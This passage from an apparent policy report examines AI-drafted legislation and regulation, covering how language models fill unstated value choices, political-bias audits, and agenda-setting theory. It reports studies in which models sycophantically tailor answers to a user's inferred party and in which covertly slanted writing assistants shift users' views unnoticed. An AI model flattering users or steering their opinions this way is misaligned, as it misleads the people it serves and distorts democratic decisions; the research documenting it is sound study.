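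If the sponsor wanted to cover everyone, that definition is a drafting error that a lawyer can fix after asking one question. But the sponsor may never have considered whether tribal governments should apply for money directly, on the same footing as states. That is a real policy question, and an AI-written definition would settle it before anyone had raised it. The example came to light because people at the drafting office know to look for this problem, so it doesn't show how many such choices they miss.

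AI may also leave staffers less prepared for that conversation. Politico's sources said that staffers who draft with AI no longer have to learn an issue as deeply, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. A staffer who had written the definition of "state" by hand would at least have had to think about it, and would be better able to answer the lawyer's question.

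Warren Burke, who heads the drafting office, told House appropriators in April 2025 that congressional offices that already have bill text can now ask for formatting only, without any legal review (Burke 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). This lets his lawyers concentrate on the clients who want their advice, which is sensible for a busy office. But it also means that a staffer can put a chatbot's draft into the official format without a drafter ever asking what the words should mean. The House can still amend such a bill later, and a serious one would probably go back to the drafting office before a committee took it up.

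Politico reported that no bill that either chamber has voted on has turned out to be entirely AI-written. That test is demanding, since Arizona's law would fail it, and so could a long bill with a dozen AI-written definitions. One staffer also told Politico that people who use AI tend not to talk about it.

### Has AI increased the drafting office's workload?

Politico's report cited a 72 percent rise in requests to the drafting office, a figure from Burke's 2025 testimony that covers only the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. The Next Web compared that testimony with his later testimony, which covers 13 months and gives a very different picture. The last row of this table is the difference between the other two rows.

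| Period | Requests, 2023–24 Congress | Requests, 2025–26 Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |
| From day 61 to the end of month 13 | 18,708 | 17,616 | −5.8% |

If the two sets of figures count requests in the same way, the office received fewer requests after the early rush than it had two years before, so members may mostly have sent in their ideas sooner. One party had also just taken control of the House, the Senate and the presidency, which might explain some of the rush.

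Burke did not attribute the early rise to AI but presented it as part of a longer trend, in which the number of bills introduced in the House grew from 6,536 in the 2015–16 Congress to 10,564 in the 2023–24 Congress. Nearly four-fifths of that growth had happened by the end of the 2021–22 Congress, which came about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Request counts are also a poor measure of the problem Politico's sources described, that each AI draft takes longer to fix. Burke wrote in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" and that text from outside, whether written by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. AI may therefore have added work without adding requests, but no count of hours has been published to confirm it.

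The office grew from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 78 in the first session of the current Congress, but its lawyers are less experienced than they used to be, and 58 percent have worked there for less than ten years. Burke also said in 2025 that the workload left too little time for collaborative drafting sessions, in which his lawyers work through a bill with the staff who want it. Those sessions are a good chance to discover choices that nobody has made, so large amounts of AI text could do harm just by leaving less time for them.

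### Does the drafting office use AI itself?

Reports disagree about how the House uses AI. Charlotte Lee, who helped design one of the House's legislative tools, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI, while the office's own lawyers cannot use commercially available AI. Engadget reported that a working group in the office had developed its own AI tool, the Comparative Print Suite.

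Burke's testimony mostly resolves the conflict. In March 2026 he wrote that a group of his staff was evaluating Microsoft Copilot, as the House had authorised, for purposes such as legal research. Copilot is a commercial product, so Lee's statement is too strong if she meant a complete ban, though it may be accurate for most of the lawyers. The House had been extending access. In December 2025, 150 members' offices had licences, according to a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation, and more became available in January.

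Engadget seems to have conflated the Copilot group with an older tool, the Comparative Print Suite. Burke had already mentioned in April 2025 that the office and the House Clerk's staff were keeping the suite supplied with data. It uses language processing to show how a bill would change existing law, and returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. It compares text but does not write any. The office uses AI, but there is no sign that it drafts bills with a language model.

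The Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm, has tested AI on summarizing bills. Its director told a House panel in June 2026 that less than 3 percent of the summaries met the agency's standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Members often rely on a summary to know what a bill does, so a bad one could hide a value choice that is plain in the bill's text.

### US agencies that write and cut regulations with AI

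The US Transportation Department has gone further than Congress in planning for AI to write law. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said at a meeting in January 2026 that it "shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes" to get a draft rule out of Google's Gemini, according to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He said the department did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one, only one that was "good enough."

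Transport regulations often settle how much risk is tolerable and who should pay to reduce it. A rule on gas pipelines can be clear, lawful and quick to write while allowing more explosions than most people would accept if asked. Speed still matters, because writing a rule can take years and a decent correction to an outdated rule may do more good now than an excellent one later. "Good enough" is a reasonable standard for the prose, but someone still has to choose the level of risk.

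The presenter at the department's December demonstration said most of a rule's preamble is "word salad" that Gemini could write. The preamble is where an agency explains its choices, such as why it set a limit at a particular level. If a model writes the explanation after someone has picked the limit, or picks the limit too, the published reasons may not be ones that any person had. GPT-3.5's justification for the water-meter law had this problem on a small scale.

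ProPublica's sources said that the Department of Transportation had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. It is unclear what the rule covered or how much of the AI's text survived. The department's staff would check the AI's drafts, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys. The plan may be less advanced than it sounds, though. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for AI rulemaking, but one senior federal technology official dismissed such talk as "very much a marketing thing".

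The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led, planned to remove regulations on a much larger scale. A DOGE presentation of 1 July 2025 described an AI tool that would analyze roughly 200,000 federal regulations and find those that the law no longer required. The plan was to eliminate about 100,000 of them by the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration, in January 2026, according to the Washington Post excerpt in Public Citizen's *WaPo*. The tool would do most of the work, with some feedback from staff. Staff would have had to dispose of almost 500 regulations a day over the 203 days between the presentation and the anniversary.

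According to the presentation, the tool had already written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders. That figure comes from the tool's promoters and has no total attached, so it could mean three rules or three hundred. The presentation's January deadline has passed, but it was only a target, and its passing did not repeal any rules. An agency normally has to propose a repeal and take public comments, as it would for a new rule.

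The tool checks whether a statute requires each rule. Deleting a rule because no statute requires it is a contested value judgment, even though the test looks purely legal. Congress often lets an agency decide how far to go, so many useful rules contain agency judgments that no statute strictly requires, for example about what a lender must explain to a borrower. People at DOGE appear to have deliberately decided once, for all 200,000 regulations, that "not required" was a reason for deletion, and nobody would necessarily decide whether any particular rule was worth keeping.

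Virginia has a similar program. In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded that year, to help cut regulation by one-third. The software scans regulations and guidance documents for ways to streamline them, and Vulcan says it can also generate proposed statutory or regulatory text, with citations. McQue's article gives the target but no results, so it is unclear how many rules Virginia has changed based on the software's suggestions, or whether any text it generated is now in force.

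Vulcan disputes parts of McQue's article, which reported that, according to the company, the US Department of Education and a regulatory reform group in South Carolina also use its tools. The article also said that Vulcan did not respond to requests for comment. Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, replied in a comment under the article that the company works with neither organization and that nobody had contacted it. He did not mention Virginia. There is little reason to doubt the Virginia order, since the governor issued it, but the other two reported customers are best left out of any count.

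Other vendors disclose even less. FiscalNote sells a platform called PolicyNote that tracks bills, helps draft them and predicts whether they will pass. The company says it has clients in all three branches of the federal government and dozens of other public bodies, but does not name them.

### The United Arab Emirates and other countries

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan of any national government. On 14 April 2025 its cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to use AI in writing new laws and revising old ones. The AI system would combine the country's laws with court judgments and data on government services, track how laws affect society and suggest changes. Officials expected it to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 percent, according to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). A law that now takes ten months would take three if this means 70 percent less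 time, or about six if it means 70 percent more speed.

BSA Law's *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025) describes a plan in which AI writes the first draft of new provisions, flags conflicts with existing law and forecasts effects, while human lawmakers edit the text and make the final decision. The Dubai law firm recommends a legal requirement for human review at every stage and regular audits of the models for bias.

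In January 2026 the UAE government presented a white paper at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It still described the system as a vision and put less emphasis on speed. One of its principles is to prioritise coherence and clarity over "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*. The AI would draft within limits humans set, and officials would judge each law in real time against defined metrics. None of these accounts names a law the system has produced.

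The choice of metrics could matter more than the drafting. Suppose the government judged a law on rental deposits by how many disputes reached court. That number would fall if landlords became more honest, but also if tenants gave up, and a system that counted only disputes would recommend changes that led to either. Whoever picks the metric makes a value judgment that influences every later revision, including unforeseen ones.

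There are fewer reports from elsewhere. British lawmakers told Hersey in 2024 that they knew of nobody in their circle who drafted legislation with AI, though some used it to summarize laws and look for gaps. NPR reported that South Korean President Lee Jae Myung drew criticism in October 2026 for citing Gemini's answer in support of letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings. Gemini had supplied an argument on a contested question about how to run the government, though it had not drafted a law. Opposition politicians could object because Lee had made his use of it public.

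## What values does a language model supply when the prompt is silent?

Asking a language model for a law that makes landlords return deposits leaves open the deadline, the penalty, who has the burden of proof and who bears the loss if a bank fails. A model that writes a complete bill has to fill in all of these. This is how a 30-day limit and a negligence charge got into the Porto Alegre bill.

### How a model fills a gap

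A language model's wording comes first from its training text, which includes statutes, contracts and legal commentary. The model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, based on patterns it learned from that text. If "within 30 days" is the most common deadline after "shall return the deposit", a draft will tend to contain 30 days, even if nobody has weighed the interests of landlords against those of tenants.

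The collection is also uneven. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) cites research suggesting that models perform better on US law than on the law of other English-speaking countries, presumably because their training data contains more of it. An Irish council that asks for a draft may therefore get a rule taken from American law, even if the draft uses Irish place names.

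Companies then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers, which changes the wordings it prefers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which this stage moved models leftward from near the political centre, and toward the opinions of liberal people with higher incomes. It is less clear whether the later training creates a leaning or brings out one already present in the earlier training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), versions of one open model from different stages of training all leaned the same way on policy and differed only in how strongly. Versions without the later training gave weak signals, but their views are hard to measure because such models follow instructions poorly.

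Companies also shape a model's values through explicit instructions. Anthropic trains its model Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, and adds written instructions on neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). A legislature that uses Claude through other software may not get those written instructions. Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator, worries that a company could also use its control over a model to influence laws about AI. But she told McQue she was surprised that a model gave her data on AI's harms when she asked for it.

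Finally, the model's answer depends on who seems to be asking. A user who mentions a tenants' union is likely to get a different bill from one who mentions a landlords' association, even if both ask for "a fair law on deposits".

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how language models fill gaps in prompts for three tasks other than legal drafting. The study listed 60 plausible requirements for the tasks, left some of them out of the prompt, and checked whether the output met them anyway. It often did, but not reliably, and the unstated requirements were more likely to fail after the developer updated the model. Stating every requirement in one prompt made the results worse, because the models had trouble with long, complex instructions. Current models may cope better, but a councillor who wanted to settle all the choices in advance would still have to think of them.

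The user may also get no sign that there was anything to decide. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that coding models' programs varied more when the task descriptions were missing details. But on one set of incomplete tasks, all ten attempts behaved identically in 50 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the version of the test. These results may not carry over to laws, but someone who requested the deposit bill ten times and got 30 days each time could reasonably conclude that 30 days was simply the rule.

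Broad wording can also fill a gap in the prompt. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), a comparison of contract clauses that models wrote, criticizes the sentence "Provider may use submitted content to improve services." The sentence reads well but does not distinguish between studying how customers use a service, training an AI model on their files, and making money from the result. A customer might accept one of these and refuse the others.

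### Past law or a set of values?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects models to fill the gaps with past law. Models learn from existing laws, he told McQue, so the time they save "may come at the cost of conformity to what we've done in the past". He is not alarmed about AI drafting in general. Interns in their early twenties write a lot of legislation, he said, and AI might do better than some of them.

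Conforming to existing law has advantages, because courts and officials know how to apply a familiar rule and people have had time to find its faults. But old laws also contain contested value judgments, and a legislator who wants to depart from them first has to notice that the draft repeats them.

The rival expectation is that models have distinctive values, which they would write into law regardless of past legislation. The best-known evidence is *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues made models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and tested whether the choices fitted a single consistent ranking. The fit was better for more capable models. Preferences over 150 policy outcomes had a left–right structure, and GPT-4o's choices implied that a life in one country was worth more than a life in another. A model that applied such a ranking to disaster compensation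 would draft a law of a kind few legislatures have enacted. However, the method forces a choice each time, so it can produce a ranking even for a model that would not apply one when writing a bill.

If Calo is right, the deposit deadline should match the most common one in existing statutes. If values drive the drafting instead, drafts should depart from existing law in the same direction on rents, wages and policing. Both could be partly true, because existing laws differ. Even a model that only copied would have to copy some laws and not others, and the later training could favour, say, the states that are kinder to tenants.

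### What tests of political leaning measure

Results from standard questionnaires mostly support the idea that models have distinctive values. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 1,540 US survey questions to six leading models. Every model's answers were closer to those of Democratic respondents than to those of Republican respondents on 57 to 63 percent of the questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 most partisan ones. Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters choose a party, and all of them fell to the left of the average member of parliament.

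*Left Leaning Models* (2025) is closer to lawmaking because it involves trade-offs. It describes an experiment in which models judged economic policies, such as a tax change or a fiscal stimulus, in 640 scenarios, each run 100 times. The scenarios varied the policies' predicted effects on growth, unemployment, inflation, debt and other outcomes. The models gave relatively little weight to debt and inflation, and their results were very similar. Many economists would give these two outcomes more weight, and a finance ministry that used such a model to draft a budget rule would want to know this.

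The companies' own tests show much less bias, but they measure something different. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics and had a version of GPT-5 grade the answers for five faults, such as expressing personal political opinions or covering only one side. OpenAI reports that its models were nearly objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, and that under 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT answers showed any sign of bias. A bill that gives landlords 30 days and makes them prove damage would probably pass OpenAI's test, because it contains no personal opinion or charged language.

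Anthropic reported scores of 95 and 96 percent for two of its 2026 models on a test of even-handedness. Testers make the same request from opposing sides, for example asking for an argument that a health law strengthens health care and another that it weakens it, as eWeek's *Anthropic* describes. A model does well if it writes both with equal care. This is a good test for a chatbot that helps people argue, but it doesn't cover a user who hasn't taken a side, such as a councillor who never thought about the burden of proof. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

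Questionnaire answers are weak evidence about the clauses a model would draft, mainly because a model's political leaning changes with the task. Barmettler also put 48 real Swiss referendums to leading models, eight of which gave usable answers. Their agreement with the left-wing Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the centrist Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums. A model's place on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referendums. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

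This looks more like attachment to the status quo than like left-wing politics, which fits Calo's expectation better. The evidence comes from only eight models, though, and some may have memorized the results from news coverage. Voting also differs from drafting, because a model can leave the old law alone by voting no but has to put something new in a bill it drafts.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that the values in models' short answers correlate only weakly with those in their longer texts. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports that when models summarized news from a balanced mix of left, centre and right-wing sources, most gave too much space to the right, though some small models leaned left.

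Another mismatch is that questionnaires ask about principles, such as whether tenants need more protection. They don't cover details such as whether a deposit must be returned in 21 days or 30, or who must prove that a scratch was there before the tenant moved in. A model could give answers that favor tenants and still draft a law in which the landlord "alleges" damage instead of "proves" it, because a statute in its training text used that word.

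### What flattery does to a draft

Models tend to adjust their answers to what the user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this on the 500 most partisan of their survey questions by adding a short phrase to each in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77 percent to 14–43 percent. When the user was instead introduced as a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93 percent. By the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

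They attribute this to the models' assumption that the user leaned left. When asked which answer the user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75 percent of the time, even though the prompt contained no information about the user. When asked to describe the user, they mostly answered a researcher, pollster or academic. A prompt for a municipal ordinance presumably suggests a different kind of user, and it is unclear what politics a model would attribute to that person.

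Flattery is a problem for both expectations because a flattering model would tailor its bills to the user's party. The user's party should make no difference to a model with firm values, or to one that simply reproduces past law, which is the same for everyone. Priestley pointed out to McQue that legislators usually want to build a case for something, and models tend to go along with them.

A model that tries to please the sponsor may not supply the choices he or she would have made, because it has to guess them. A Republican who grew up in rented rooms may want strong deposit rules, but a model that knows only the party would supply what a typical Republican wants. The model also has less chance to please the sponsor in small provisions, because few people have a partisan view on whether a city should replace a stolen meter in 30 days or 20. It probably falls back on common wording there.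 The negligence charge in Porto Alegre fits this pattern, since a model that was only trying to please Rosário would probably not have added it.

### How alike are different models?

If every model filled gaps in the same way, a legislature could not avoid a model's choice by switching to another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models in detail, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the answers using numbers that represent meaning and found that answers from different models were 71 to 82 percent similar on average. Two models from the same maker wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page on wealth and self-help.

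*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original study's similarity test was too easy to pass. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look alike even if the ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of answer pairs with different ideas exceeded the test's threshold of 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two or three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. But neither study measured how similar people's answers would be, and the answers varied more when the prompt asked for variety.

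This measure works poorly for legal text. "The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days" and the same sentence with 90 days would probably score as nearly identical. Counting the choices themselves works better. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for metaphors about time, and found that about 80 percent of 750 answers from 15 newer models compared time to a river. The rest used many other images, which correspond to the unusual deadlines that a reviewer would probably miss after only one request.

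Makers do differ on some political subjects. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six models write essays, speeches, policy briefs and similar texts in Swedish on 107 proposals, which gave 148,302 responses. This is closer to drafting than a questionnaire is. They scored each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely for it). Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, ChatGPT usually wrote balanced text, and Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender:

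| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Dual citizens may be deported | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Teenagers may receive life sentences | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

The positive scores are probably too high for all the models, because some of the "neutral" prompts asked why Sweden should adopt a proposal, which invites support. A Gemini model did the scoring, and people had not finished checking its scores. The prompt wording is less likely to explain the gap between Grok and the others, since they all got the same prompts. When the prompt called a proposal a bad idea, every model wrote against it at least 97 percent of the time, so the differences between models matter mostly when the user has not taken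 a position.

Barmettler found much less variety on his Swiss questionnaire. The leading models from 19 families agreed with each other more than politicians from the same party did, and the country a model came from did not predict its position. The makers may share an outlook on general principles but disagree on a few divisive subjects.

A model's answers can depend as much on the language of the prompt as on which company built the model. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98 percent of the referendums, Claude on 94 percent, and Mistral on 50 percent. Llama voted yes on 65 percent of the proposals in German and 94 percent in Italian. If drafting works the same way, a bilingual canton could get two different rules from one model, depending on the language of the request.

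*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal article on contracts, considers clauses that name a model to settle what the parties left out, and argues that the choice of model would matter economically and politically. Legislatures make a similar choice when they buy AI licences, as the US House did with Copilot, but their choice determines what a bill's sponsor sees before anyone has agreed to anything.

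### Counting value choices in drafted law

In the experiment that comes closest to testing AI lawmaking, Ricaud and Galushko (*Can AI agents make law?*, 2026) had six families of models write 40 constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. In each session, one model played six or seven characters, such as an idealist, a libertarian and a pragmatist, who debated and voted on the text. The researchers then sorted the 627 clauses by subject.

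The drafts shared about six core themes, including protection from arbitrary termination and a right to due process, though the prompt had pointed toward much of this. Beyond the core, each model family had its own emphasis. Z-AI's model devoted half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS devoted 12 percent. These results give some support to both expectations, that models inherit common values and that each maker's models have a different slant.

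Most of the clauses adapted human law to a new subject. Mistral's model copied the definition of consent in the European Union's data protection law almost word for word. The models did worst where past law offered no template. They treated an agent's power to rewrite its own goals as if it were a kind of learning, and made it a right in 41 of 49 clauses. Whether agents should have that right is a contested value judgment, and the models seem to have settled it by applying the nearest familiar concept.

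The models also copied legal phrases without the provisions needed to apply them. Of the 86 clauses on ending an agent, only 18 specified who may do it, and 27 demanded due process or something similar without naming anyone to provide it. Such a clause appears to settle the question but leaves the decision to whoever applies it, much like the "adequate" security measures in Porto Alegre. Only 13 of the 40 constitutions mentioned humans, who appeared more often when the scenario let them enter the agents' world. If the prompt doesn't mention an affected group, the draft may not either.

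These findings are hard to apply to a deposit law. No legislature has a constitution for AI agents to copy, the characters had built-in political views, and no human drafters did the same task for comparison. The study also counted subjects, which does not show who gains and who loses.

Other related experiments don't test which values a model supplies when the prompt doesn't specify them. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares models' reasoning about Romanian bills with the bills' official explanations, but the bills had already been written. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a model designed income tax schedules for a simulated population and raised social welfare by 93 percent over the US schedule. But the researchers made the value judgment when they defined welfare.

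No published experiment seems to have had models draft ordinary statutes from short prompts and counted the value choices in the drafts, though one would not be very difficult to run. Researchers could take 50 subjects on which existing laws differ, such as deposits, dog bites and stolen meters. For each subject, lawyers would list the choices any law on it has to make, the options for each choice, and who benefits from each option. Several models would then draft each law 20 times from a one-line prompt, in more than one language, with and without a sponsor from a named party. Professional drafters and legislative staff would work from the same prompts. Coders who did not know the source of a draft would record each choice, each blank, and each question the drafter asked the sponsor.

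If existing laws were split evenly between periods of 14, 30 and 60 days, and 19 of 20 AI drafts used 30, that would be extreme conformity, because the drafts would erase a disagreement that the statutes still show. If the drafts favored tenants, workers and suspects more often than existing laws did, that would be evidence of distinctive values. If they changed with the sponsor's party, flattery would be the better explanation.

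The human drafts matter most for judging the risk, because a tired staffer who copies another city's ordinance also fills the gaps without thinking about them. If the staffers' drafts turned out much like the models', AI would have changed who does the copying more than it changed the content of the law.

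## Do the people who review a draft notice its value choices?

A deadline or penalty that a model picked becomes law only if everyone who later handles the draft leaves it unchanged. Many people may handle the draft, but they check for different things, and it is rarely anyone's job to ask whether a rule is fair.

### What each reviewer looks for

Legal drafters check whether the text works as law, including whether each cross-reference points to a real provision and whether the bill fits with existing statutes. Committee members look for political trouble, such as a cost nobody mentioned or a group that will complain. Most other legislators, and nearly all voters, know a bill by its title and perhaps a sentence of summary. "Landlords must return deposits on time" is a fair summary of the invented deposit clause whether the landlord "proves" damage or only "alleges" it, so readers of the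 summary alone can't tell the two versions apart.

Reviewers can catch a wrong citation much more easily than a debatable burden of proof, because they can look the citation up. To question the word "proves" in a draft, they have to think of "alleges" unprompted and then work out who would win under each wording.

Reviewers also have less power to change a value choice than to correct an error. A nonpartisan lawyer can correct a citation without asking anyone, but she has to raise a change to the burden of proof with the sponsor, who may be busy or think it a technicality. She also has less reason to try, because a false citation embarrasses her office, while few people would blame the office for a burden of proof that the legislature voted for.

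Better models may narrow this gap a little, because drafters with fewer false citations to fix have more time to question staff about policy. But a clean draft also gives readers fewer reasons to stop and think.

### Why a majority can pass a rule it does not much like

Reviewers may notice a value choice, dislike it and still pass the draft if the only alternative is the old law. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes what happens when one party, the "agenda setter", writes a proposal that others can only accept or reject. An example is a school superintendent who proposes a budget to local voters.

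Suppose a council is considering a penalty for landlords who return deposits late. There is no penalty now. The councillor with the deciding vote thinks $50 would be right, and she dislikes a penalty more the further it is from $50 in either direction. If nobody can offer an amendment, she will vote for any penalty of more than $0 and less than $100, because it is closer to $50 than no penalty is. A drafter who wants to be harsh can write $99, one who wants to be lenient can write $1, and either bill will pass.

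The drafter has more freedom when the old rule is worse. If the penalty already stood at $30, the deciding councillor would accept only figures between $30 and $70, and if it stood at $50 she would reject every change. For an old rule *q* below her ideal *m*, the range runs from *q* to 2*m* − *q*. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a bridge, where voters will agree to spend more on a replacement the worse the old one is. They warned that forcing government programs to restart from zero every few years could strengthen the agencies that propose the new budgets, since legislators would accept a bloated program to avoid having none.

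A language model only partly resembles Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter, who knows what the voters want and pushes for the largest budget they will accept. A model that drafts a deposit bill has no stake in the penalty and will probably write a common figure. But the vote on its bill is just as uninformative. If penalties of $20, $50 and $90 would all pass, passing $90 shows only that a majority preferred it to no penalty. This problem is likely to be worst on new subjects, where existing law has no provision and the range of figures that would pass is wide.

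Bills also bundle many choices into one vote. Suppose the deciding councillor values free replacement of stolen water meters at 40 points and an exception for negligent households at minus 15. She will vote for the package because it is still worth 25 points to her. A bill can therefore pass unanimously, as the one in Porto Alegre did, even if nobody likes the exception.

### What weakens the drafter's power

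Allowing amendments is the most direct way to prevent the result. If any councillor can move to replace $99 with $50, the motion will win, and no other figure can then beat $50. In the US House, members usually get the chance to propose such changes in committee.

Amendments help much less if one person controls them. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied a legislature in which a single agenda setter, such as a committee chair, makes every proposal over several rounds and can adapt each one to the last vote. In a small example that fits their account, the existing law is Z, the chair does not vote, and the four people rank the possible laws as follows:

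| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The chair first proposes Y, which two of the three voters prefer to Z. She then proposes X, which two prefer to Y, and finally W, which two prefer to X. The council ends up with W, although all three voters would rather have kept Z.

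They can't prevent this by looking ahead. If they reject Y in the first round, the chair still has two rounds left and can move them from Z to Y and then to X. Two of the three prefer W to X, so they accept Y. Ali and colleagues prove that with enough rounds the chair gets her favorite policy in a wide range of cases, including almost all cases where the policy has three or more dimensions. A deposit bill with a deadline, a penalty and a burden of proof has three. The result depends on a fixed end to the bargaining, because the chair has much less power if the others can always reopen the question.

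These results are theoretical, but agenda control also seems to work in practice. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew partly out of a real committee decision, concluded that it appears possible, within a range of circumstances, to control a group's decision through the agenda alone. The researchers did not know how wide that range was.

Rival drafts also reduce the drafter's influence, and AI may make them easier to produce. An opponent who could not afford a lawyer can now produce a complete alternative bill in an afternoon, which gives the deciding councillor a choice between $99 and $50. Rival drafts help less on points that neither side thought about. If both sides used similar models, both bills might have the same 30-day deadline.

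The third safeguard is an attentive opponent. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that voters know exactly what the proposal contains, which is optimistic for a long bill. Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, assumed that voters know the old law but not the details of the new one. With no other information, they must choose between the old law and whatever the drafter likes best. A drafter who wants a $140 penalty then has no reason to propose $99, because voters could not see the concession.

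In Lupia's model, a trustworthy endorser who reveals only whether a proposal lies to the left or the right of the old law makes people more likely to vote as they would with full information. A tenants' union or a landlords' association could do this for a council voting on a deposit bill. It is harder to think of a group that would study a bill on stolen water meters, and an endorser who hasn't read the negligence clause can't warn anyone about it.

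### Experiments on people who write or decide with AI

All these models assume that reviewers know what they want. Several experiments suggest that an AI assistant can change that.

In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest got suggestions from a language model that the researchers had secretly prompted to favor one side. People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of the people who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who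 wrote alone. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The assistant influenced hurried writers more. The researchers scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good). The assistant shifted the posts by an average of 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. The slower writers may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is worrying for offices that use AI to save time. Laziness does not fully explain the shift, since participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help and took only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant.

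Few people noticed the slant in their assistant's suggestions. Only 10 percent of those whose assistant agreed with them thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those whose assistant disagreed. A sponsor is therefore least likely to question a draft that favors his or her own views.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell University published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. More than 2,500 people wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, some of them with a biased assistant that completed their sentences. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. A disclaimer like the one ChatGPT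 displays did little to prevent the shift, and about three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The same study found that a plain list of the same arguments changed people's views less than the assistant did, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. A staffer who writes a bill with a chatbot is in much the same position as the study's essay writers. Most reviewers only read the finished text, so the committee lawyer who receives the bill is closer to the people who read the list.

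*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. The AI's suggestions appeared while participants were still forming ideas and drew them toward a particular framing, which they then put into their own tone and combined with their own experiences. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect. If something similar happens with legislation, a staffer who sees "within 30 days" in a draft may weigh 30 days against 20 and never ask whether an independent body should hold the deposits.

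*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a council's work. The researchers asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide leftover funds among four services. Each person submitted an allocation, discussed it with a version of GPT-3.5 and then revised it. Some got a neutral version and others a liberal or conservative one, without being told which. The table shows how far people's allocations moved, in percentage points of the budget, when the model's political bias was opposed to their own party.

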